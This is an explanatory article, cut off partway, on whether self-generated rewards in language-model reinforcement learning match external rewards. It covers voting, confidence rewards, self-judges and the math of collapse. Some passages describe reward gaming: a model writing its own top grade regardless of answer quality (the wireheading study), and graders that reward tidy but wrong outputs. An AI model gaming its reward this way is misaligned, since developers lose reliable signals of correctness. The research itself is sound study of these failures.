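# Self-generated and external rewards in language model training: are they equivalent?

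## What a self-generated reward is, and what "equivalent" can mean

A self-generated reward is a training score that a language model computes for its own output. An external reward comes from a source that does not depend on the model, such as a person, a separate scoring model, an answer key, or a program that checks the answer. Developers can use either kind in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces outputs, something scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Whether the two kinds of score lead to the same trained model depends on how the model computes its own score and on what counts as "the same".

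If a model could score its own answers as well as an external source does, its training would need only questions. This would avoid the expense of external scores, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. Scores that reflect preferences need human annotation, mathematics needs expert solutions, and programming needs test suites and machines to run them. Spending more may not always help. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that where models reach or surpass human experts, reliable answers to check them against become very hard to get. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) worry in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that scores fitted to human preferences may hold a model at the human level.

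### How a reward changes a model

The language model under training is the *policy*. For each prompt $x$ it gives every possible output $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. It produces $y$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. A *reward* $R(x,y)$ is a single number assigned to the finished output.

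The simplest rule for turning rewards into weight changes is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. After the policy has produced an output, the algorithm changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\bigl(R(x,y) - b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more likely, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. If the bracket is positive, the update makes $y$ more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The reward usually comes only after the response is complete, as in the setup of *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), and REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action, a simplification that *Back to Basics* (2024) defends. The same bracketed value therefore weights every token, including those in a sound step of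 a response that reaches a wrong answer.

The term $b$ is the *baseline*, roughly the expected score. Subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average, provided that $b$ does not depend on the sampled output, as *ARCA* (2026) notes. The baseline can be a running average of past rewards, as in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025). Another option is to sample several outputs for the same prompt and give each one a baseline equal to the average reward of the others. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) does this with eight outputs at a time.

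For example, a model might sample eight outputs for the question 17 × 24. Three end in the right answer, 408, four end in 308 because they drop a carry when adding 340 and 68, and one ends in 418. An answer key gives the three correct outputs a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. For each correct output, the other seven rewards average 2/7, so the bracket is 1 − 2/7, or about +0.71. For each wrong output, the other seven rewards average 3/7, so the bracket is 0 − 3/7, or about −0.43.

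Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), another method that recurs in the literature, also samples a group of outputs per prompt, but it subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It also limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the objective in one update, and penalises drift from a frozen reference copy of the model.

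Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one judged better than the other. It raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model. The standard formula uses only which output was preferred, not a numerical reward.

Much of the information in a reward therefore never affects the weights. Adding one point to all eight scores changes nothing for either the leave-one-out version of REINFORCE or GRPO. Doubling all the scores also leaves GRPO's group-relative scores unchanged. If a self-judge overrates every output by the same amount, that error does no harm, because the update depends on how the judge ranks and spaces the outputs within the group.

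Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update never points in a direction that lowers the expected reward. The proof assumes that the source of the reward stays fixed, as an answer key does. A policy that scores outputs with its current weights violates this assumption because each update also changes how it scores them, so establishing where training leads requires a different argument.

### From a human rating to a self-assigned grade

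We can order the possible sources of reward by whether the score changes when the policy's weights change but the answer and its working stay fixed. The table shows how eight sources would score the eight outputs for 17 × 24. The numbers are invented, and where outputs with the same answer would get different scores, the table gives their average.

| Source of the reward | Three outputs ending in 408 | Four ending in 308 | One ending in 418 |
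|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (1 to 5) | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate reward model (any number) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Answer key or program check | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen self-judge (0 to 5) | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Live self-judge (0 to 5), first update | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Agreement reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Confidence reward (mean log-probability) | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| Grade inside the output (0 to 1) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

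The top three rows are external rewards. A person reads the working and rates it. A *reward model* is a separate network that developers fit to human comparisons and then usually freeze; it takes a prompt and a response and returns one number (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). It can be wrong, for instance by scoring a tidy layout too highly, but its errors do not change when the policy changes. An answer key or a program compares what the policy wrote with 408. Training on this kind of check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, abbreviated "RLVR" in several paper titles.

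A *self-judge* is the policy, or a copy of it, with a prompt that asks for a score. If the judge is a frozen earlier copy, it is a fixed function, like a separate reward model, so the assumption in Williams's proof holds. But unlike a separate reward model, it shares the policy's initial errors. If the policy began training with a tendency to drop carries, the judge has the same tendency and adds no outside information about 17 × 24. Discussions of "self" versus "external" rewards tend to conflate whether the scorer changes during training with whether it adds information. The frozen self-judge shows that these are separate properties, since it stays fixed but adds no outside information.

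A live self-judge changes as training proceeds. In Yuan and colleagues' procedure, the model writes four responses to a prompt, then grades each out of 5 on a rubric that covers relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It grades each response three times, and the procedure averages the scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair for DPO (ties drop out), and the resulting model writes and grades the responses for the next round. The judge therefore changes between rounds but stays fixed within each one. On the numbers in the table, DPO would favor the best 408 output over the 418 output, and the four 308 outputs would probably contribute nothing. The researchers first taught the model to grade using examples whose rankings agreed with people's, but it receives no human information about the particular responses it grades afterwards.

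An *agreement reward* needs no grading prompt. It counts final answers across the policy's own samples and pays for the most common one:

$$R(x,y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ ends in the most frequent answer among } y_1,\dots,y_N,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Papers usually call this majority voting, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the rule is really a plurality, so 308 wins with four votes out of eight. With the leave-one-out baseline, the bracket is then +0.57 for every 308 output and −0.57 for the rest, so training makes the right answer less likely. The method assumes that consistent answers tend to be correct, and on many questions they are.

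A *confidence reward* does without answers altogether. It reads the probabilities that the policy assigned while writing. He and colleagues collect five formulas for it, of which the plainest is the average log-probability per token,

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Zhao and colleagues prefer *self-certainty*, the average divergence between a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary and the policy's next-token distribution. It is high when the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, whichever of them it picks. Either formula can be computed from a frozen copy of the policy instead of the policy being trained, and Zhao and colleagues tried both. Neither formula measures whether the multiplication is correct, and the outputs with the dropped carry score best in the table only because their wording is the most routine.

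In the bottom row, the policy writes the grade as part of its output. Africa and Ting define the action as a pair $(y,g)$, an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and set the reward equal to $g$. Yuan and colleagues' self-judging procedure does not reward the grading text, so a change in how the model grades is a side effect of learning to answer. Here the update acts on the grade's own tokens and directly makes high grades more likely. The reward is a fixed function of the full output, answer and grade together, so Williams's assumption holds and his theorem applies, but the theorem only guarantees pressure towards higher grades and implies nothing about the answers.

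### When the model checks its own work

Some setups are harder to classify. He et al. trained two small models on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Such an expression is hard to find but easy to check. The policy wrote an expression, and the same policy then received a prompt to check it against the rules: it had to be valid, use only the given numbers, use each exactly once, and equal the target. The policy's verdict, true or false, served as the reward. He et al. class this as an external reward, alongside compilers and proof checkers, because the signal rests on a verification procedure and not on the model's confidence.

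The argument fits this experiment less well than it fits a compiler, which does not get worse at checking as the model changes. The policy did the Countdown checks itself, in words, with weights that training was altering. The quality of the checking depended on the model, since the smaller base model could handle only one of two checking prompts, while an instruction-tuned version could handle both. A change in the weights can change the verdict on a fixed expression. By the test above, this is a live self-judge, though its task is unusually easy. If a few lines of code evaluated the expression instead, the same procedure would yield an external reward.

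How much that matters depends on how much easier it is to check a solution than to solve the problem. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Self-Questioning Language Models* that in arithmetic checking is hardly any easier, since verifying an answer takes about as much work as computing it. For 17 × 24, a rough check rules out 308, because 17 × 20 is already 340. But telling 408 from 418 more or less requires multiplying again, with the same tendency to slip as in the first attempt.

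For arithmetic, Chen and colleagues therefore use the agreement reward. For programming, they have the model write five unit tests (small checks of a program's behaviour) along with each problem, and they reward a solution by the fraction of tests it passes. Running the code in an interpreter provides information the model did not have, but the model wrote the tests, so the standard of correctness is still its own. This reward therefore does not fit neatly into either class, self-generated or external.

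### Four senses of "equivalent"

Suppose two training runs start from the same model, one with a self-generated reward and one with an external reward. They could be equivalent in any of these senses:

1. Same update: on one batch of outputs, both rewards change the weights identically.
2. Same performance: after a fixed amount of training, both models do equally well on a test.
3. Same end state: if training goes on until it settles, both runs arrive at the same policy.
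4. Same later behaviour: both models generalise equally well to new tasks, and learn equally fast from further training.

The same update is the easiest of these to settle, because it is a matter of arithmetic. Standard implementations treat rewards and baselines as constants in the update, as the description in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) makes explicit, and a constant carries no trace of where it came from. Suppose one of the four slips on 17 × 24 had not happened. The eight outputs would then contain four 408s, three 308s and a 418, the agreement reward and the answer key would give identical scores, and the weights would move identically. With the original eight, the two rewards push 408 in opposite directions. One changed sample makes the difference. (A developer could instead differentiate through the confidence formula itself, so that the score is no longer a constant. That is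 a different algorithm, and in Zhao and colleagues' trials it failed.)

If the two rewards matched on every batch and both runs drew the same random samples, the weights would be the same throughout, and equivalence in the other three senses would follow. With the same samples, any difference between the runs must therefore start at a batch where the scores differ in a way that changes the update. When the reward is live, however, a match on one batch is weak evidence of a match on the next, because the update also changes the scorer in the self-rewarded run.

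Equal performance is a looser standard, and most published comparisons use it. Zhao and colleagues, for example, report that confidence training matches answer-key training on mathematics benchmarks. Two models can reach the same accuracy with different weights and by answering different questions correctly. Whether their performance is equal also depends on when the researchers stopped training and what they tested. This standard may still be enough for someone who wants to train a model briefly on a known kind of problem.

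Whether self-generated and external rewards lead to the same end state matters to anyone who hopes to keep training without labels indefinitely. Early agreement does not establish that they do, and He and colleagues describe runs that match at first and diverge later. Experiments can provide only partial evidence, since real runs stop before training has provably settled. Much of the argument has to be mathematical, with assumptions that researchers can check against actual training.

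Two models can look equal in every other respect and still behave differently later. Schulz observes that an evaluation scores a model's answers at a single point in time, so two models that give the same answers get the same score, even though the next round of training may change one far more than the other. Schulz calls the speed of this further learning *plasticity*. Two models can differ in plasticity even if their outputs are identical on every prompt, because some rescalings of a network's weights change how fast it trains without changing its outputs. Schulz therefore standardises the scale of the weights before comparing how quickly two models learn.

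## What mathematical analysis predicts

Given the same starting weights and the same samples, a self-rewarded run and an externally rewarded one can separate only where their scores differ. Anyone who expects a self-generated reward to act differently therefore has to point to a place where the scores come apart. There are three candidates:

1. *Different errors.* The model scores some outputs wrongly that the external source scores correctly.
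2. *Moving scores.* Each update changes the policy, and with it the score that a fixed output would get next time.
3. *Trained grading.* The update acts directly on the tokens that make up the grade.

A frozen self-judge differs from an external reward only in the errors it makes. With agreement rewards, confidence rewards and live self-judges, the scores also change as the model trains. When the grade is part of the rewarded output, as in Africa and Ting's set-up, training also reinforces the grading itself.

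Moving scores also raise a technical point about what the training maximises. If the reward $R_\theta$ depends on the weights, the gradient of the average reward has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\bigr].$$

The first part of the gradient is the ordinary REINFORCE update. The second is the direction that would raise the scores if the outputs stayed fixed. Standard implementations treat the score as a constant and drop the second part, so self-rewarded training is not guaranteed to increase its own average reward. If the reward is the total log-probability of the output, the second part averages to exactly zero because probabilities always sum to one, so dropping it does not change the expected update. With self-certainty as the reward, the second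 part does not cancel, and it pushes the model directly toward more peaked distributions, whatever the output.

### One prompt, two possible answers

The effect of scoring errors is easiest to see on a prompt with one correct answer and one wrong one. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where the *logit* $z$ is a single number that stands in for all the weights. Each answer earns a reward of 1 or 0. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that a correct answer earns 1, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that a wrong answer does.

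REINFORCE moves $z$ by the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled answer. That gradient is $1-p$ for the correct answer and $-p$ for the wrong one. The policy samples the correct answer with probability $p$, so the average push on the logit is

$$p\cdot \mathrm{TPR}\cdot(1-p) \;-\; (1-p)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}\cdot p \;=\; p(1-p)(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

A constant baseline does not affect the average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same dependence for GRPO, which also divides the push by the standard deviation of the rewards. This division changes the size of the push but not its sign. The scorer's quality matters only through the difference between the two rates.

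An answer key has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so its push is $p(1-p)$. Now suppose the policy samples three answers and rewards those that match the majority. A correct answer earns the reward if at least one of the other two samples is also correct, which has probability $1-(1-p)^2$. A wrong answer earns it with probability $1-p^2$. The difference is $2p-1$, and the push becomes

$$p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

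the formula from which Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, builds a larger theory.

| Probability of the correct answer | Push from an answer key | Push from a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.160 | −0.096 |
| 0.4 | 0.240 | −0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.048 |
| 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.072 |

At $p = 0.6$, the answer-key reward and the vote reward both push the model towards the correct answer, but the vote reward pushes only a fifth as hard. At $p = 0.4$, the push from the answer key is the same as before, while the push from the vote reverses, away from the correct answer. The answer-key reward pushes hardest at $p = 0.5$, where the vote reward gives no push.

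A bigger vote does not remove the disagreement. With nine samples the push at $p = 0.6$ roughly doubles, to 0.10, and with very many it approaches the key's 0.24. But at $p = 0.4$ it approaches −0.24. A large vote imitates an answer key on prompts where the model is usually right, and an inverted answer key on the rest. (With more than two answers the threshold is lower than a half: a correct answer with 30% of the probability wins if the wrong ones scatter.)

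With a vote of three, the dropped gradient term also happens to average to zero. Raising $p$ increases the correct answer's expected reward and decreases the wrong answer's, and these changes cancel when weighted by how often each answer occurs. Training therefore does increase the average agreement reward, which is $1-p(1-p)$. This function has equal maxima at $p=0$ and $p=1$ and a minimum at $p=1/2$. The average reward under an answer key is $p$, which has a single maximum at $p=1$.

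A self-generated reward can still raise average performance. Suppose a model trains on 100 prompts, 80 with $p = 0.6$ and 20 with $p = 0.4$, and training on one prompt doesn't affect the others. Sampled accuracy starts at 56%. Voting makes the model certain of the right answer on the first group and the wrong answer on the second, so accuracy rises to 80%, while an answer key raises it to 100%. Someone who stopped both runs early, or tested only on prompts like those in the first group, could easily find no difference between the two rewards.

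The formula also covers the case where grading is trained. If the model has learned to write the top grade after any answer, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward. TPR minus FPR is then zero, and the reward doesn't push the model toward either correct or wrong answers. Africa and Ting give a lemma about how a run reaches that state.

### Errors that stay put and errors that move

External rewards make mistakes too. Test suites miss bugs, and people misread proofs. So the contrast cannot simply be between accurate and inaccurate scores.

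Rad and colleagues show that scoring errors are fairly harmless if the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are both constant and TPR exceeds FPR. Training then always moves the model towards the correct answer and ends where a perfect answer key would have taken it, though it needs roughly twice as many steps if the difference between the rates is one half. If FPR exceeds TPR, training moves just as surely towards the wrong answer. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial scoring errors, accuracy rose or fell depending on which rate was higher.

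By that analysis, a noisy external reward leads to the same end state as a perfect one, but at a different speed. A majority vote behaves differently because its error rates depend on $p$. A vote of three has a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.64 at $p=0.6$, but a TPR of 0.64 and an FPR of 0.84 at $p=0.4$. Rad and colleagues note that error rates may drift in this way as the policy and scorer evolve together, in which case the formula still gives the direction of learning at each moment but no longer guarantees the end state.

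Rewards with constant error rates can also be corrected. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) adds artificial errors to the rewards in mathematics training, accepting 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 20% of correct ones. Subtracting 0.1 from each reward and dividing by 0.7 restores an average of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Training with the corrected rewards came close to training with clean ones. The same correction for a majority vote would divide by $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. This requires knowing whether $p$ is above or below one half, which amounts to having the answer key.

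Real scoring errors only partly match the theory. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tests it with programming test suites that let some faulty solutions through. TPR still exceeded FPR on average, so the theory predicts that wrong solutions should not spread, and in three model families they did not. The theory also predicts that wrong solutions die out, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their share drifted down in one family and stayed flat in the other two, including in a continuation at twice the length. The averages also hid differences between tasks. Close to half of the reward that leaked past the tests went to real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

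That concentration matters because the result that training slows but ends in the same place assumes that all wrong outputs to a prompt are equally likely to be rewarded. Without that assumption, even a fixed scorer can make accuracy rise and then fall. Suppose 60% of outputs are correct and are rewarded 80% of the time, 20% are wrong but neatly laid out and are always rewarded, and 20% are wrong and messy and are never rewarded. The overall FPR is 0.5, below the TPR of 0.8. At first the messy outputs become rarer and accuracy rises. Once they are gone, the remaining wrong outputs are rewarded more often than the correct ones, and accuracy falls towards zero. The scorer never changes and could be either a frozen external reward model or a frozen self-judge, so a rise and fall in accuracy does not, on its own, show that the rewards were self-generated.

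*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that with an exact external check, under mild conditions, GRPO's probability of success converges to a fixed point above the reference model's. However, in Rad and colleagues' model, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because the policy never samples it and so can't be rewarded for it. When there are several correct solutions, GRPO ends up concentrating on whichever was most likely at the start, so external rewards also sharpen the distribution, but among the correct outputs.

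### Where repeated voting leads

He and colleagues prove what happens when a model votes, trains on the result, and votes again. Their objective is the average reward minus a penalty, of weight $\beta$, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If one round's votes stayed fixed and training ran all the way to the optimum, each output with the majority answer would have its probability multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, after which all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. In terms of the total probability $p_{\text{maj}}$ of the majority answer,

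$$\frac{p_{\text{maj}}^{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{maj}}^{\text{new}}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_{\text{maj}}}{1-p_{\text{maj}}}.$$

In the 17 × 24 example, if half the probability is on the wrong answer, 308, three such rounds with $\beta = 1$ would raise that probability to 73%, 88% and then 95%.

An actual run goes only part of the way before the next vote. To cover this case, the theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes ("majority stability") and that each update raises that answer's probability ("effective learning"). Under these assumptions, $p_{\text{maj}}$ converges to 1 at a geometric rate. The final policy is the original one restricted to outputs with the initial majority answer, so the different outputs that give 308 keep their relative frequencies, and the probability of any output that gives 408 falls to zero.

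If an answer key supplies the reward instead, the same algebra shows that training converges to the original policy restricted to *correct* outputs. The two kinds of training therefore converge to the same policy on any prompt where the model's initial most probable answer is correct. On all other prompts, they converge to policies with no outputs in common.

This prediction is only as reliable as its two assumptions, and majority stability is the more fragile one. He et al. checked it on four problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 samples per vote. The leading answer never changed, and over 50 steps its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5%. Their ordinary runs use eight samples per vote. With two possible answers and $p = 0.6$, a vote of eight picks the less likely answer 29% of the time if ties are broken at random. These errors should mostly average out over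 many updates, but when two answers start out almost equally likely, chance may decide which one comes to dominate. Because each problem was trained alone, the check also leaves out any effect of training on other problems.

The effective learning assumption needs to be stronger, because a probability can rise at every step and still stall, as in the sequence 0.5, 0.6, 0.65, 0.675, which approaches 0.7. The appendix to He and colleagues' paper therefore assumes that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. Plain policy-gradient training of the two-answer model violates this assumption. When the remaining error $\varepsilon = 1-p$ is small, an update removes an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so the fraction covered keeps shrinking. The error still goes to zero, but like one over the number of steps, which is much slower than a geometric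 rate. Rad and colleagues likewise find polynomial rates for GRPO, so the predicted endpoint seems more reliable than the predicted speed.

The derivation also assumes that the KL penalty applies to each round's drift from the *current* policy, so the reference point moves with the model. GRPO usually penalises drift from a frozen reference copy instead, which means the odds of the majority answer can never exceed $e^{1/\beta}$ times their original value. An answer that starts at 50% can then reach at most 73% with $\beta = 1$, but more than 99.99% with $\beta = 0.1$. A strong penalty would stop the sharpening well short of certainty, but it would also stop learning from correct votes.

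He and colleagues sketch a proof that extends the argument to most confidence rewards. The proof does not cover self-certainty, because the next-token distributions along an improbable output can also be sharply peaked, so a higher score need not mean a more probable output. They still expect, based on intuition, that self-certainty will sharpen the policy.

Training can seriously damage a model even when the scores stay fixed. In one test, He and colleagues collected one round of votes on 1,024 prompts and used only those votes for 1,024 updates. The model's agreement with the votes reached 100%, and its accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks dropped to zero. That many updates on one stale batch might harm a model under any reward, so the damage may not be specific to voting.

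### Confidence, and the gap between generating and checking

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) explains in terms of computation how a self-generated reward can help without bringing in outside information. It defines *sharpening* as any process that tilts a base model towards responses with a higher self-reward. It uses *sharpening mechanism* to mean the phenomenon that the responses with the highest self-reward also perform best on the task. A model may assign its highest score to an excellent response and yet rarely produce it, because finding the best complete response among astronomically many is hard. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, can miss it. Training on self-generated rewards does this search once, so that ordinary sampling finds the response afterwards.

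On this account, the model's scores contain "hidden knowledge" that training makes usable. Training therefore improves the model's outputs only if self-reward correlates with quality. The paper treats the successes of earlier self-improvement methods as strong evidence that this correlation exists in many settings, but acknowledges that there is no reason to expect it in advance.

With log-probability as the self-reward, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective raises each output's probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescales. For $\beta=1$, this means squaring, so three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 end up at about 0.62, 0.35 and 0.04. This sharpening preserves the ranking of complete outputs, but the most probable output may not give the most probable answer, so confidence and agreement rewards can favour different answers. Suppose the model reaches 408 by six routes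 of 10% each and 308 by a single route of 40%. A vote over many samples would sharpen the model towards 408 and log-probability would sharpen it towards 308, so the end state of self-rewarded training depends on which self-reward is used.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for repeated rounds. In each round the model generates $n$ pairs of responses, scores them by log-probability under its current weights, and trains on the differences with a DPO-style loss. The score stays fixed within the round and is recomputed for the next. After $T$ rounds, with high probability, the fraction of prompts on which the model gives its own top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of order

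$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\right),$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $\kappa_0$ measures how diffuse the starting model is: it is the average of one over the probability of the model's top response. Its influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and this is the sense in which iteration overcomes a poor start. With a single round it can be fatal. Fu and colleagues construct cases where no one-round method works reliably unless $n$ is large compared with $\kappa_0$.

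The theorem makes substantial assumptions. The class of models must contain the optimum of each round's objective, and the KL weight must be small. Across all prompts and rounds, the constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top response, and $\gamma$ is the smallest lead of that response over the next most likely one. The theorem therefore also assumes that the model never spreads its probability too thinly across responses. For long outputs, $c$ is tiny. A response of 100 tokens at 90% probability each has a total probability of about 0.00003, so the first term becomes small only when $n$ is well above $1/c$, which is roughly 38,000 in this case.

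The bound concerns the probability that a model assigns to its own most likely response, whether or not that response is correct. This matters for the comparison with external rewards because a model that has become certain of a wrong answer to every prompt satisfies the bound perfectly. Fu and colleagues present the result as a safeguard against collapse, which holds if collapse means that the model never settles on a response. It does not protect against confident error, which He and colleagues' theorem predicts for prompts where the model starts out wrong. It also does not cover Yuan and colleagues' procedure, where the score is a written judgement and need not track log-probability.

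A written judgement can escape the logic of sharpening because checking is sometimes easier than producing, as it is in Countdown. The margin by which a model does better at checking than at producing is the *generation–verification gap*. One natural way to measure it is to take the accuracy of the outputs the model accepts and subtract the accuracy of all its outputs. In the two-answer case this comes to

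$$\frac{p(1-p)(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})}{p\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}},$$

whose numerator is the push on the logit and whose denominator is the fraction of outputs that the model accepts. A positive gap and a push in the right direction are the same condition.

Suppose the model is right 40% of the time, and its self-judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then 64% of the accepted answers are correct, and the push is +0.12, compared with −0.048 for a majority of three on the same prompt. A self-generated reward can therefore overturn the model's own majority, provided the judge doesn't simply repeat the policy's errors. In arithmetic it probably does, since checking a product means computing it. The push stays positive only while the judge accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A live judge's rates change with its weights, and even a frozen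 judge faces a changing mix of wrong answers, as in the example of the neat and messy outputs.

### Many problems at once

All these arguments treat each prompt separately, so they don't explain a result from He and colleagues, in which agreement training stayed stable on up to 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. If training merely sharpened the model towards its initial answer on each problem, the number of problems should hardly matter.

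Ding proposes that the problems interfere with one another because they share parameters. In his model each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −, either of which may be the correct one. The logit for answering + to problem $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone and $v$ is common to all. In a language model $v$ could stand for anything that shifts every answer the same way, such as a preference for short answers or for a particular number, and $\lambda$ is the strength of that shared influence. With a vote of three and learning rate $\eta$, the average change per update is

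$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle, \qquad F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is now the probability of answering + and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average over all problems. The first term is the familiar sharpening. It slows down as $N$ grows, because each problem receives only a $1/N$ share of the training. The shared parameter collects the signal from every problem, so the second term does not slow down.

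Suppose half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, each with 62% confidence (a logit of 0.5 either way). The pushes cancel and $v$ stays put. Now let a chance run of samples shift every logit by 0.1 towards +. The problems that lean + become more confident and push harder, at 0.067. Those that lean − become less confident and push back at only 0.047. The average is about 0.01 in the direction of the shift, so the shift grows. With an answer key the sums come out the other way, at least where the model already leans towards the correct answers. The problems whose answer is − have become harder, so they push at 0.240 against 0.229 from the others, and the shift shrinks. (Labelled training is not immune to trouble of this kind. Ding cites work by Fan and colleagues in which collapse spreads between related problems there too.)

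A common shift grows under voting only while the model is undecided, with probabilities between about 21% and 79%. Past that range, extra confidence weakens the push and the shift dies away. So there is a race. Either the individual problems become confident first and lock in their separate answers, or the shared bias grows large enough to flip the minority. More problems mean slower individual sharpening and more time for the bias to grow. The critical number of problems is

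$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\bigl[F^\star/F(a)\bigr]},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the shift, $a$ is the size of the initial logits, and $F^\star \approx 0.096$ is the value of $F$ at the edge of the undecided range. Above $N_c$ every problem ends up with the same answer, the agreement reward goes to 1, and accuracy drops to whatever that one answer earns by chance.

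The formula leaves the effective size of $\delta$ open, so Ding calibrated the numerator to about 2.6 by locating the transition in simulations of the same model, with real sampling and voting. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $a=0.5$, the formula then gives a critical size of a little over 500, and the fitted value was 536. In larger runs at this setting, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Across different couplings, $N_c$ varied as $\lambda^{-2.2}$, close to the predicted inverse square. A sixteenfold change in batch size changed $N_c$ by a factor of only 2.2. When all problems began outside the undecided range, none changed its answer, even with training ten times as long. GRPO collapsed at nearly the same size as REINFORCE. Using more samples per vote raised the critical size, which reached 1,557 with sixteen samples.

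The theory also predicts that coupling between problems can make collapse less likely. This happens if sharpening the model on one problem makes it more confident in its existing answers to others, as one might hope when a network generalises. In the simulations, enough of this kind of coupling prevented collapse at every size up to 32,768 problems.

These simulations mostly confirm that the algebra describes the model it was derived from. Ding ran a stricter test on small Transformers, the type of network behind language models. The task was to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with labels, Ding trained the networks on their own majority votes, in 924 runs across 22 conditions and a range of dataset sizes. One version of the network was built so that swapping the two halves of the input always reversed its answer, which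 removes any direction that moves all answers together. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back at a strength at least equal to the network's response to training on a single problem, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. For experiments at this scale, this is very strong evidence that a shared direction can cause the failure.

Predicting collapse in advance went less well. Ding's best predictor, which used measurements of each network before self-rewarded training, got the majority outcome right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have scored 73%. The predictor ranked runs sensibly by risk, but its average predicted probability of collapse was 0.46, and 71% of the runs collapsed. One ordinary network had essentially no problems in the undecided range and should have been safe, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Part of the reason is that the theory assumes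 the coupling between problems stays fixed, but training changed it drastically in some networks within a few passes over the data.

Ding tried to fix this by adding a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch, which in theory suppresses the shared bias. The networks stopped giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because they learned a balanced rule unrelated to the sums. A real network has many directions that move large groups of answers together, and when the bonus blocked the strongest one, another became dominant. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so it is still a conjecture that this race explains the jump between 128 and 512 problems in such models.

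## Training runs that use the model's written judgements

Training on written judgements helps only while the judge accepts correct outputs at a higher rate than wrong ones. Only experiments can show whether a model meets this condition when it judges its own work. A clean test would train two copies of the same model with the same prompts and algorithm, change only the source of the scores, and compare the trained models using an evaluator not used in training. Most published comparisons differ from this design in some way, which limits what they can show about whether self-generated and external rewards are equivalent.

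### Two self-scored rounds on Llama 2

Several later papers take the procedure of Yuan and colleagues as their baseline. They began with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters, and produced three successive models from it:

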